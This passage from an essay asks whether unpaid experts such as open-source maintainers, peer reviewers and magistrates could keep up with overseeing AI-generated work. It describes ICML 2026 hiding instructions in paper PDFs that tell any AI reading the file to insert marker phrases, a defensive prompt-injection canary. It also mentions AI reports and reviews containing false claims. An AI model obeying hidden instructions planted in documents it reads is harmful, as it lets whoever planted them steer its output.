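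These assumptions are generous in some ways. The table assumes a doubling that lasts for decades, but in Germany the increase in Wikipedia edits faded within months. It also treats an expert who hasn't practised for 20 years as equal to one who still works in the field. But displaced experts with a secure income might give far more than five hours a week, and some could spend part of that time teaching.

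To keep the field at 1,000 experts, another 20 people a year would have to learn it with no career ahead of them.

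## Volunteer maintainers as reviewers of critical software

For decades, open-source programmers have done unpaid expert work on code that banks, hospitals and governments rely on. Since 2025, people with AI tools have been sending them far more work to check. If non-market motives can sustain expert oversight anywhere, they should be able to do so in open source.

The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, is one of the best-documented cases. It is installed an estimated 30 billion times, in phones, cars, printers and kitchen equipment. Daniel Stenberg has led the project for almost 30 years and has worked on it full time since 2019. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he says he does the work mainly because he loves it, though he also has a family to feed.

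### What a maintainer does with a change or a report

Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. When someone proposes one, a maintainer first considers whether it belongs in the project. If so, she reads the code, runs the tests and looks for side effects that the tests would miss. She may send the change back several times before she merges or rejects it. Merging is also a commitment, because the author may disappear and leave her to fix the code five years later.

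A vulnerability report claims that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the existing code. Stenberg must first find out whether the flaw is real and how much harm it could do. If it is real, he writes a patch, works out when the flaw entered the code and writes a public advisory. Throughout, he keeps in touch with the reporter and the rest of curl's security team.

A maintainer's review is expert oversight of AI whenever AI wrote the change or the report, even if the maintainer doesn't know it. She can reject the work, and she has to see problems that an outsider would miss. In November 2026 OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 findings. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, one of them had the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have replaced correct code and created the vulnerability that the report warned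 about.

Real flaws can be just as hard to see. Websites aren't allowed to set a cookie for a whole domain such as co.uk, because curl would then send it to unrelated British sites. curl checks for this against a public list, but it accepted such cookies if the web address ended in an extra dot. Stenberg says curl fixed this in June 2026, along with at least two other problems caused by trailing dots.

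### Whether enough eyes find every bug

In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people work on a program, someone will soon find each problem and someone will see how to fix it.

A large group of people is likely to find a bug only if they actually read the code, and a program used by millions may have been read by only two. Suppose each reader independently has a 1 percent chance of noticing a particular bug. A thousand readers will almost certainly find it, but a hundred will miss it 37 percent of the time, and two will miss it 98 percent of the time.

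Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, showed how large that gap can be. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length, and get the message back. It didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive other contents of the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. A second developer had reviewed the change that introduced the bug. It stayed in released versions for two years, in code that anyone could read but only one person worked on full time, before researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon found it independently. It became public in April 2014.

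Lasse Collin maintained XZ, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and then deliberately released versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into some servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 while investigating why logins took half a second longer than usual.

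Defenders of open source can fairly claim XZ as a success, because the open code let Freund trace the delay to the backdoor before it reached most users. But he wasn't reviewing XZ. Part of the attack was in the release files but not in the public code repository, so a volunteer who read the repository carefully would have missed that part. Jia Tan also gained access by offering to help an overworked maintainer.

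Most open-source code has few readers. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, lets users mark projects they like with a star. Only 10.3 million of its roughly 125 million projects have ever received one, according to Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. Stars measure popularity, and people can read code without leaving one, but it's unlikely that many strangers are checking the other 92 percent.

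### Who the maintainers are

The often-quoted figure that 60 percent of maintainers are unpaid comes from Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers and sold their support to businesses. Grams describes the company's mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. Sixty percent called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in 2023. Another 24 percent earned some of their income from maintaining projects, and 12 percent earned most or all of it that way.

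The 60 percent consists of 44 percent of respondents who would have liked to be paid and only 16 percent who wanted to stay unpaid. Many of the 44 percent may also do the work out of interest or duty, since wanting to be paid doesn't mean that money is their motive. "Unpaid" refers only to the maintenance, and the survey results don't show how many of these hobbyists learned to program in a paid software job or support themselves with one.

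Unpaid maintainers often have nobody to check their work. Sixty-one percent of them maintained their projects alone, compared with 26 percent of paid maintainers. Grams notes that SLSA, a set of security standards for software, was meant to require two people to review every change, but the first full version dropped the requirement because so many projects have only one maintainer.

Tidelift (2024) also found that paid maintainers were 55 percent more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. This doesn't show that money made them more careful, since well-run projects may attract both money and help. The survey also gives the maintainer of an obscure package the same weight as the maintainer of a widely used one, so it shows that solo volunteers are common but not what share of critical software they look after.

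In the 2024 survey, 22 percent of maintainers had quit and another 38 percent had considered it, according to heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit*. Tidelift found almost the same total in late 2022, and Grams's *Maintainer burnout is real* describes that total as the share who had quit or considered quitting one of their projects. Someone who quits one project may continue with another, so these figures probably overstate how many experts are lost.

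The psychologist Miranda Heath studied why maintainers burn out by reviewing academic research, analysing 57 pieces of community material and speaking to seven developers, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. Her *Burnout in Open Source* describes a "double shift", in which a developer works full-time and then spends hours on a project that started as a hobby. Users make demands, some of them insulting, and companies that depend on the code rarely offer money or thanks.

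Heath also found that open-source developers are unusually conscientious, and that many feel guilty about leaving requests unanswered even when they have no obligation to reply. So a civic motive that brings people in can also wear them out. But she also cites a figure that 73 percent of software developers burn out at some point in their careers, which must include many salaried developers. Without a comparison between paid and unpaid maintainers, her material can explain how volunteers burn out, but it can't establish that volunteering makes burnout more likely.

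### When most AI reports were wrong

From 2019 curl paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* credits the scheme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which the project paid over $100,000. During 2025 the share of reports that were real fell below 5 percent, as people submitted plausible but false reports written by AI. The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026. Besides the AI reports, Stenberg complains, in a passage LWN quotes, of people who would argue at length for a finding but wouldn't write a fix.

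Godot, an open-source video game engine, had a similar problem with proposed code. In its 2026 contribution policy, the project explained that AI had made changes easier to write, while the work of reviewing them and the number of people able to do it had stayed the same. Godot was already short of reviewers and could no longer ignore the problem.

Godot's maintainers also found AI contributions demoralising. Reviewing is tedious, but a reviewer can usually feel that she is teaching a newcomer who may one day review code too. If her feedback goes to an AI instead, she finds it much harder to justify giving up her free time. The maintainers' experience supports the prediction from self-determination theory that correcting AI would be less rewarding than correcting a junior colleague, and suggests that AI could reduce the supply of volunteer reviewers even if its code were good.

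The drawing toolkit tldraw, which people often mention alongside the other two, differs from them because it belongs to a company with investors and commercial customers. In *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026), its founder explains that tldraw would automatically close code contributions from outsiders because so many were poor AI work. Ruiz writes code with AI himself, but code from people who didn't know the project overwhelmed his team. Paid staff evidently find such contributions a burden too.

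### When most AI reports became right

The reports then improved. From March 2026, about 15 or 16 percent of those sent to curl described real vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reports also arrived about twice as often as in 2025. Together, these changes meant that curl was receiving more than six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities as in the worst period. When Stenberg asked online, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and git, said they were seeing the same trend.

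Better reports made the maintainers' work harder. Maintainers can close a false report as soon as someone shows it's false, but they have to take a real one through every step. Suppose a false report takes an hour to dismiss and a real one takes ten hours to deal with. If 100 reports arrive and 5 percent are real, they take 145 hours. If 200 arrive and 15 percent are real, they take 470. This leaves out ordinary bugs, which aren't security problems but still need fixing, and which made up about 43 percent of curl's reports earlier in 2026.

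The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had a larger increase in security reports. Its security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day by March 2026, most of them correct, according to *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), a comment by the kernel developer Willy Tarreau. The project had to add more maintainers to the list. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities per release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Most of these are probably minor, because the project records almost any fix that might affect security as a vulnerability. Most kernel developers work for companies, which gives the project a reserve of experts that a hobbyist doesn't have.

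Raymond was therefore partly right. AI now reviews code too, and it has found many bugs that people missed. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg counts 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl between January and November 2026, after programmers had scrutinised it for decades. But the second half of Raymond's claim, that someone will easily see the fix, looks weaker, because bugs have become easy to find but still take a maintainer's time to judge and repair.

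People also kept reporting bugs in curl after it stopped paying for them in January. Stenberg describes hundreds of reports within a few months. Some of these people presumably want credit or are promoting an AI product, so the reports aren't proof of public spirit. As with the economists' comments on Wikipedia, people seem more willing to point out errors than to correct them.

### Whether the maintainers kept up

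curl's security team has seven members, according to Stenberg (2026), and customers who buy support contracts pay for some of the maintainers to work full time. It is far better staffed than a typical hobby project. Even so, the team came close to breaking down.

On one day in May 2026 the team received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He wrote that the team could have ignored the reports but felt responsible for software it had helped put on devices all over the world.

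In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg recalls that within days they felt relieved and began to enjoy programming again. He didn't know whether attackers had benefited, but said he would be surprised if they had. He had promised paying customers that their support would continue, and it did, so the pause affected only unpaid work. This was reasonable of the maintainers, but it is a problem for any plan to base oversight on goodwill.

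They still dealt quickly with the most serious flaw. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported that a malicious server could take control of a computer that was uploading a file to it. curl's security team confirmed this within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Users could install the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. An attack would have been very difficult because it depended on, among other things, the size of the upload and the exact arrangement of the computer's memory.

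Less serious flaws had to wait, and curl relaxed its secrecy to cope with them. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers, who can also read the reports, more time to exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The maintainers also now treat more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs.

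Anthropic's scanner sent the maintainers 45 findings in November. They classed five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and four as not real problems. They reached a first verdict on all 45 within days, but 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed when Stenberg described the results.

The curl team repaired the worst flaw in time, as far as anyone knows, but fell behind on the rest. It is less clear how a solo maintainer would manage. She would have no colleague to take over while she rested, and probably no customers whose fees would let her spend more time on the work.

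Even a prompt fix protects only the people who install it. Attackers can use the same AI tools to look for flaws, and Stenberg expects users to take even longer to install fixes than projects take to produce them.

### A model of maintainers without an audience

AI could also remove some of people's reasons for maintaining software. Koren and colleagues examine "vibe coding", in which a person describes what she wants and an AI agent chooses and combines open-source packages. She may never learn which packages it used, in which case she won't read the documentation, report bugs to the maintainers or buy their other products.

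In the model, a developer pays to build a program before knowing how good it will be. Once she knows, she decides whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost, which covers packaging, documentation and maintenance. In return she gets a reward for each user, such as a better reputation, job offers or sales. She shares the program if:

reward per user × number of users ≥ cost of sharing

Better programs attract more users, so developers share only those above a certain quality. In equilibrium, this gives:

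number of shared programs = reward per user ÷ (cost of sharing × constant)

The constant depends on how much programs differ in quality and how readily users switch between them.

Users can work with a program directly or through AI. If AI makes a program *ζ* times as useful as direct use does, the share of use that goes through AI is:

AI share = ζ^θ ÷ (1 + ζ^θ)

Here θ measures how readily people switch between the two. Koren and colleagues illustrate the formula with θ = 3.5. The table uses that value and assumes that the developer gets no reward from people who go through AI.

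| Usefulness of AI compared with direct use (ζ) | Use through AI | Shared programs (100 without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31 percent | 69 |
| 1.0 | 50 percent | 50 |
| 1.2 | 65 percent | 35 |
| 1.5 | 81 percent | 19 |

A modest improvement in AI can therefore remove a large part of the audience. AI also makes programs easier to build, which encourages more people to start. But more programs then compete for the same users, and in this model the two effects cancel out exactly, so easier building raises the average quality of shared programs but not their number. This rise in quality would be AI's only effect if only professional developers used it and everyone else kept using programs directly.

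Koren and colleagues conclude that the loss of rewards outweighs the savings once ordinary users switch too. Fewer people start projects, which makes later projects more expensive because developers build software out of other software. In the long run, there are fewer shared programs of lower average quality, and users are worse off despite having better AI. Open source would stay at its present scale only if the reward per user stayed close to what it is now.

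They have some evidence for the first step. Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for designing websites, is more widely used than ever, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and that revenue is down by nearly 80 percent. One company's experience can't confirm the whole chain of effects, but it shows that the use of a project can grow while the rewards to its maintainers shrink.

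The model fits unpaid maintainers poorly because it ties every benefit to the number of direct users. That works for sales and reputation, but a programmer who enjoys the puzzle would get much the same pleasure with no users. Because the model omits this motive, it probably overestimates how many projects would disappear. The surviving projects would be the ones somebody found interesting, which may not be the ones hospitals run.

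curl's experience points to a different problem, because AI brought it more attention. Koren and colleagues count a bug report as the kind of engagement that rewards a developer, but several hundred lines of AI-written text about an unlikely flaw are mostly a cost to her. In their formula, doubling the cost of sharing reduces the number of shared programs as much as halving the reward does. A maintainer could face both at once, with fewer visitors who might thank or hire her and more reports to read.

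### Help from AI and limits on who may contribute

Maintainers can use AI as well, and those at curl do. In October 2025 they finished working through 809 possible problems that two AI tools had flagged. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* says that about 15 percent were real and that the team had fixed them. He later began asking two AI reviewers to check his own changes, which lets a maintainer get a second opinion without waiting for a colleague.

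A good report includes a small program that triggers the flaw, so that maintainers can see it for themselves. Reporters once found these programs hard to write, but AI now writes them well. Its suggested patches are less reliable. A few from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but people more often had to work out the repair themselves.

AI is weaker at triage, or deciding which reports matter. The scanner called all 45 of its findings vulnerabilities, and the maintainers agreed on five of them. A maintainer who let a similar tool set her priorities would spend most of her time on flaws that users are unlikely to encounter. Stenberg adds that human reporters are bad at triage too. AI triage may improve quickly, given how much the reports themselves improved within a few months. For now, the maintainers' judgement keeps the workload manageable.

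Other projects have reduced the work by restricting contributions. Godot bans AI agents and substantial AI-written code, and requires anyone with three or fewer accepted changes to get permission before proposing a new feature. Newcomers can start with bug fixes and documentation, so maintainers get to know them before they attempt anything large. The note-taking app Joplin went further. Its *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* says the project will close newcomers' contributions without reviewing them, because it has too few people to review and maintain the code.

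Banning newcomers saves reviewers time immediately but later leaves a project short of experienced contributors, much as a firm that stops hiring juniors later runs short of senior staff. Every long-term contributor was once a stranger whose first change somebody read. Godot's rules seem the better compromise because they still let newcomers in, though reviewers have to keep teaching beginners while the backlog grows.

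Even curl has no successor lined up for its leader, Stenberg, who worked on it purely as a hobby for 23 years. He opposes naming one, relies on thorough documentation instead, and says the others on the project could carry on if a truck hit him tomorrow. He may be right, since several of them already assess vulnerabilities with him. If a project lost its only maintainer, a newcomer would have to learn from the project's files how to assess them.

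## Unpaid peer reviewers

Academic publishing has relied on unpaid experts for much longer than open-source software has. Before a journal publishes a paper, other researchers in the field usually check it for mistakes, almost always unpaid. This is probably the world's largest system of unpaid expert checking, since nearly every academic field uses it and every new paper needs reviewers.

### What a reviewer does and what she gets in return

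When a manuscript arrives, a journal editor first decides whether it deserves a review. If so, the editor invites two or more researchers who know the subject. Each reads the manuscript, judges whether the methods and evidence support the conclusions, and sends back a report with a recommendation, but only the editor can reject the manuscript. The authors may then revise it, and the reviewers may look at it again.

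Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers in a similar way but all at once. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, had to read the whole body of a paper but could skip its appendices. Authors in this field often put proofs in an appendix, so a reviewer could follow the rules without checking the proofs.

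*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) mentions only a few journals that pay reviewers: some medical journals pay statistical reviewers, and some finance journals pay for quick reports. Most universities seem to expect their academics to review, but Aczel and colleagues know of none with an explicit policy on how much time it should take. According to *The limitations to our understanding of peer review*, hiring and promotion committees give little credit for reviewing.

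Reviewers do see new work early, and they may want to stay on good terms with an editor who will one day handle their own papers. According to *Scientific sinkhole*, researchers also generally see reviewing as a way to give back to the scientific community. They review other people's papers because they need others to read their own carefully.

A reviewer's salary usually covers the time spent reviewing, although Aczel and colleagues note that some scholars regard it as volunteer work. Few reviewers have had to decide whether they would keep reviewing without a research job.

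### How reviewing adds up to 130 million hours

To estimate how much reviewing journals receive, Aczel and colleagues started with the 4.7 million articles in a large database for 2020. They assumed that journals accept 55 percent of the manuscripts they send out for review, which implies another 3.8 million that reviewers read and journals then rejected. An accepted paper gets two reviews in the first round and one in the second, while a rejected paper gets two:

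reviews = 3 × accepted papers + 2 × rejected papers

This gives 21.8 million reviews. At six hours each, they took about 131 million hours, roughly the working time of 74,000 full-time employees in the United States. Aczel and colleagues valued the time at the average of a postdoctoral researcher's wage and a full professor's. For American reviewers, this came to $69.25 an hour, or $1.5 billion for the year.

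The inputs are rough. Publons, a company that records reviewers' work, estimated the numbers of reviews per paper from its general knowledge of the industry. The figure of six hours per review comes from reviewers' recollections. Other surveys found a median of five hours and an average of 8.5, which would put the total at 109 million or 185 million hours. Aczel and colleagues consider their figure an underestimate because they chose cautious values and the database doesn't include every journal.

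Even the lowest of these totals is more than 80 times the 1.3 million hours a year that the country in the staffing example needs. Peer review is therefore the best evidence that unpaid experts can do a great deal of checking. But the average reviewer writes only 4.73 reviews a year, which at six hours each is about half an hour a week. A salaried researcher can fit that in because her job already keeps her up to date with the field. Someone without such a job would have to keep up in her own time.

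### Whether reviewers are unqualified, unwilling or overlooked

An editor may struggle to find a reviewer because very few people understand the subject, because many do but are too busy, or because the editor keeps asking the same few and overlooks the rest. Training more experts would help in the first case, but it would be a slow and expensive way to deal with the other two.

Most of the evidence from journals points to busy and overlooked reviewers. Austrian social scientists surveyed for *The political economy of academic publishing* received an average of 16.7 requests each in 2019 and wrote 7.55 reviews, or about one review for every 2.2 requests. Charlotte Beaudart, a biomedical researcher at the University of Namur in Belgium, gets up to 20 or so invitations a day and declines as many as 90 percent, according to TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale*. Nobody could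 accept that many, so her refusals reflect how editors choose reviewers more than how willing she is to review.

Aczel and colleagues note that editors disproportionately ask senior researchers, who turn up more often in literature searches and whom the editors are more likely to know. In a 2016 model of biomedical publishing, Michail Kovanis and colleagues estimated that 20 percent of researchers did between 69 and 94 percent of the reviewing in 2015. They found that the supply of potential reviewers exceeded demand by at least 15 percent in every scenario they tried. So biomedicine seems to have had enough qualified people, at least before generative AI.

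AI conferences have grown so fast that they may be short of qualified people. The table's figures for ICML come from Kim and colleagues, those for NeurIPS from its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), those for AAAI from *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), and those for ICLR from ICLR (2026). The figure for ICLR 2027 is less certain because it comes from a social-media post by Hiemstra (2026), who shared a claim that the conference had received more submissions than in all its previous years combined.

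| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 in 2020; 21,575 in 2025 | 20,518 in 2025 |
| ICML | 6,538 in 2023; 24,661 in 2026 | 17,886 in 2026 |
| AAAI | about 15,000 in 2025; over 30,000 in 2026 | over 28,000 in 2026, including senior members |
| ICLR | 19,525 in 2026; about 60,000 in 2027 | 18,054 in 2026 |

At the 2026 ratio of reviewers to submissions, ICLR 2027 would need about 55,000 reviewers, three times as many as the year before. AAAI nearly tripled its committee in a year when its submissions doubled, though only to about 28,000. But Biswas and colleagues warn that a wider pool may be less experienced. NeurIPS had to appoint many first-time area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, and found that existing reviewers weren't always qualified to judge new topics.

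The matching of reviewers to papers also got worse. Some researchers had formed rings to review one another's papers favourably, so NeurIPS relied less on reviewers' stated preferences and more on software to assign papers. The organisers believe this made the reviews noisier. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in the private discussion.

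Acceptance rates at NeurIPS were similar to those in earlier years, and the organisers think standards held up on balance. But a steady acceptance rate doesn't show that the right papers got in. There is much stronger evidence that peer review is under strain than there is about how many more mistakes the strain causes.

### Making authors review

The conferences found so many reviewers partly because they stopped relying on goodwill. ICML requires submitters to nominate a qualified author of each paper as a reviewer, with some exceptions, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help run the review process. If a reviewer neglects her duties, the organisers may reject all her papers unread. NeurIPS adopted a similar penalty in 2025 and confirmed 11 cases in which a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

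Compulsory reviewers may still care about doing the job well, but they have a strong career reason to do it at all. Papers at these conferences help researchers get jobs, so the reward is a form of later pay. Compulsory reviewing, though unpaid at the time, is therefore weak evidence that people review out of civic duty.

It also works only if the people who submit papers are able to review them. Suppose each paper needs four reviews and each paper with a qualified author supplies one reviewer. Then:

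reviews per reviewer = 4 ÷ share of papers that supply a reviewer

If each paper gets four reviews and every paper supplies one reviewer, each reviewer writes four. If 80 percent of papers supply one, each reviewer writes five. If half do, each writes eight, which would take 48 hours at six hours per review.

ICLR reports that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author on the final list of reviewers. Some of those authors may have been capable of reviewing, but the conference accepted their papers at about half the usual rate. The organisers expect the share of such submissions to be much higher in 2027. In response, ICLR now lets each author submit at most one paper with no author who has previously published in a major machine-learning venue.

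AI makes this problem worse because it lets people produce work in fields they don't understand. Someone who has an AI system write a paper in such a field adds to the reviewers' workload but can't review other papers in return. Similarly, a welfare office that used AI to make 10,000 decisions a week could check another office's decisions in exchange for having its own checked only if it still employed people who knew welfare law.

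Another response is to accept less work. arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before review, received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. From October it limited each person to two submissions a month, according to The Insider (2026). Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that arXiv has between 150 and 300 volunteer moderators, who screen papers without reviewing them in depth. In September that meant at least 135 papers each. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council blames a relatively small share of authors who submit many poor papers, so a limit per person seems sensible. Such a limit would be harder to impose on a company whose customers want more AI output.

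### Reviews that AI wrote

Some overloaded reviewers have used AI to write their reviews. Pangram, an AI-detection company, analysed all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21 percent as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). More than half showed some sign of AI use. No independent reviewers checked Pangram's analysis, and AI-detection software can classify a review as AI-generated when a person wrote it and used AI only to polish it.

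ICML 2026 provides better evidence because its organisers measured AI use in several ways. They divided reviewers between two policies. One banned AI, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish text but not to judge the work. Nobody who insisted on using AI had to work under the ban.

To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each PDF where human readers wouldn't see it. It told any AI system reading the file to include two phrases in the review, picked at random from a list of about 170,000. If both phrases turned up, someone had almost certainly given the paper to an AI. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban at one in 10,000. The table shows how much AI use each method found among people who had agreed not to use AI.

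| Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Reviews containing both phrases | about 1.5 percent |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted using AI | 22.5 percent |
| Pangram's software | Reviews not classified as human-written | about 48 percent |

The hidden instructions caught only people who pasted AI text straight into their reviews, and word of the trick had spread early. The survey probably missed some violators too, since it excluded those the organisers had caught and others may not have confessed. Pangram's figure may be too high because of polished text. The true rate is uncertain, but many reviewers clearly broke a rule they had accepted. Those who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload.

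The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers they caught (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They penalised these reviewers for breaking a promise and deliberately did not judge the quality of the reviews.

Kim and colleagues found little sign that the policy affected the outcome. They randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of these papers and 26.5 percent of those that stayed, and the average scores were almost identical. These results are reassuring about limited AI help, but the permissive policy didn't allow AI to judge papers, many reviewers ignored both policies, and nobody knows which decisions were correct.

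None of this shows how often AI-written reviews are wrong, though some certainly are. ICLR (2025) told authors how to report reviews full of false claims or invented references. TecnoAndroid reports that two Italian medical researchers, Giovanni Tripepi and Maria Fusaro, got two identical reviews of the same paper and concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI. When that happens, the editor may not realize that she lacks a second independent opinion.

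Human reviewers also miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which researchers planted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

### When the conference supplies the AI review

AAAI used AI openly at its 2026 conference, giving each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system assessed each paper in stages, ran code to test the mathematics, searched for related work and criticised its own draft. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. Biswas and colleagues report that it finished the reviews in less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. OpenAI covered the cost with donated computing credits. At the American wage that Aczel and colleagues used, a six-hour human review costs about $415.

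Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses. On average, they rated the AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49 percent that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said the AI review changed their view of the paper.

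These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and authors may prefer a thorough, polite review to a correct one. Still, the results suggest that AI can do much of the searching for errors while people decide which ones matter.

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus, and an AI judge preferred the AI's review every time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Three former journal editors, who looked at only ten pairs, preferred the AI's review in 87 percent of cases. The political scientist Paul Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls their paper interesting but says it doesn't substantiate its headline claims. King and Worthington worry that AI reviews could push science towards conventional ideas, and King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what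 counts as good science.

If journals stopped asking for human reviews, researchers would save an enormous amount of time, but they would lose a regular chance to practise finding errors in other people's work. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, and they need the practice most.

### Volunteers who look for fraud

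Some volunteers check papers after publication. Nobody keeps a register of these volunteers, and many write under pseudonyms on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Those repeatedly named in the news probably number in the dozens.

A few people can still find many problems in published papers. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik inspected the images in 20,621 biomedical papers by eye. In 2016 she and two colleagues reported inappropriate duplications in 782 of them, or 3.8 percent, and at least half of these looked deliberate. In January 2024, after the biologist Sholto David wrote about suspicious images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, the institute said it would seek to retract six papers and correct 31.

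A person can notice that two photographs are identical without understanding the experiment they are supposed to show. This lets one investigator work across many fields, but she can't detect a badly designed experiment this way if its images are real.

Anonymity usually protects ordinary reviewers. In November 2025 a software flaw exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 ICLR papers, about 45 percent of the total, according to ICLR (2025). The organisers soon received reports of threats and harassment by people who wanted better scores. They restored the scores from before the discussion with authors and gave every paper a new area chair.

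Investigators who use their own names can face lawsuits. In 2023 three professors who run the blog Data Colada said they had found evidence of fabricated data in four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School. Gino, who denies wrongdoing, sued them and Harvard for $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims the following year, but by then supporters had donated more than $300,000 towards the professors' legal costs. Bik, who left a paid job in 2019 to investigate papers full time, faced a legal complaint from the French microbiologist Didier Raoult after criticising his research.

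People who find faults in commercial AI systems would often be criticising companies with far more money than a professor has. A university might help its staff with a lawsuit, but an unpaid overseer with no employer would have to pay for her own lawyer or reconsider publishing.

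## Civic duty and unpaid public office

Academics who review papers for free can hope that others will review theirs. Some volunteers do demanding work for strangers who will never return the favour, and they come closest to acting purely out of civic duty.

People's actions often leave their motives uncertain. A juror who attends court to avoid a fine may also feel a duty to be there. The best evidence of civic duty comes from people who serve when they could refuse without losing anything.

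### Magistrates and their legal advisers

Magistrates are volunteers who judge criminal and family cases in England and Wales. The role has existed for over 650 years, according to the Magistrates' Association. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Minister launches magistrate recruitment drive* (2026) reports that magistrates hear around 95 percent of criminal cases, though paid district judges also hear some cases in the same courts. Magistrates can send people to prison, and in January 2026 the government was planning to raise their maximum sentence from 12 months to 18, according to The Independent's *Government to recruit thousands of volunteer magistrates to tackle court backlog*.

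Magistrates don't need a legal background. The Ministry of Justice's *Thousands of new magistrates wanted in 2026* (2026) lists the qualities that recruiters look for most: good communication, a sense of fairness and the ability to see an argument from different sides. New magistrates receive training and have an experienced mentor for their first year. A paid legal adviser sits with them in court and advises on the law. Thomas Wilson became a magistrate after leaving the Royal Air Force because he wanted to keep serving the public, and he says nobody expected him to be an expert. He adds that the role has made him a better employee, so magistrates may get more from the role than the satisfaction of doing their duty.

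Each magistrate must serve at least 13 days a year. If a day in court lasts six hours, 14,500 magistrates supply at least 1.1 million hours a year, not far below the 1.3 million that the staffing example requires. But magistrates usually sit in threes with one legal adviser. If volunteer overseers worked the same way, 25,000 volunteer hours a week would require about 8,300 hours from paid experts, or 333 people working 25 hours each. Panels of three would also complete only a third as many checks as the same volunteers working alone.

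There were nearly 30,000 magistrates in the late 2000s. The justice minister Sarah Sackman (2026) told Parliament that there were 14,008 in 2018 and 14,466 in February 2026. Governments closed about half of the magistrates' courts during the 2010s and recruited few new magistrates as caseloads fell, so the drop in numbers doesn't show that the public's sense of duty halved.

The government now wants 21,000 magistrates by 2028/29. It appointed a record 1,657 in the year to April 2026, but so many others left that the total grew by just over 600. At that rate, reaching the target would take more than nine years, according to the Magistrates' Association's *We welcome the rise in new magistrates* (2026).

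Even so, magistrates seem to stay much longer than most volunteers. Judging from the figures, about 1,000 left that year, or roughly 7 percent, which would mean an average stay of about 14 years. If volunteer overseers stayed that long, rather than the four years assumed in the staffing example, a country with 10,000 of them would need about 700 new ones a year instead of 2,500.

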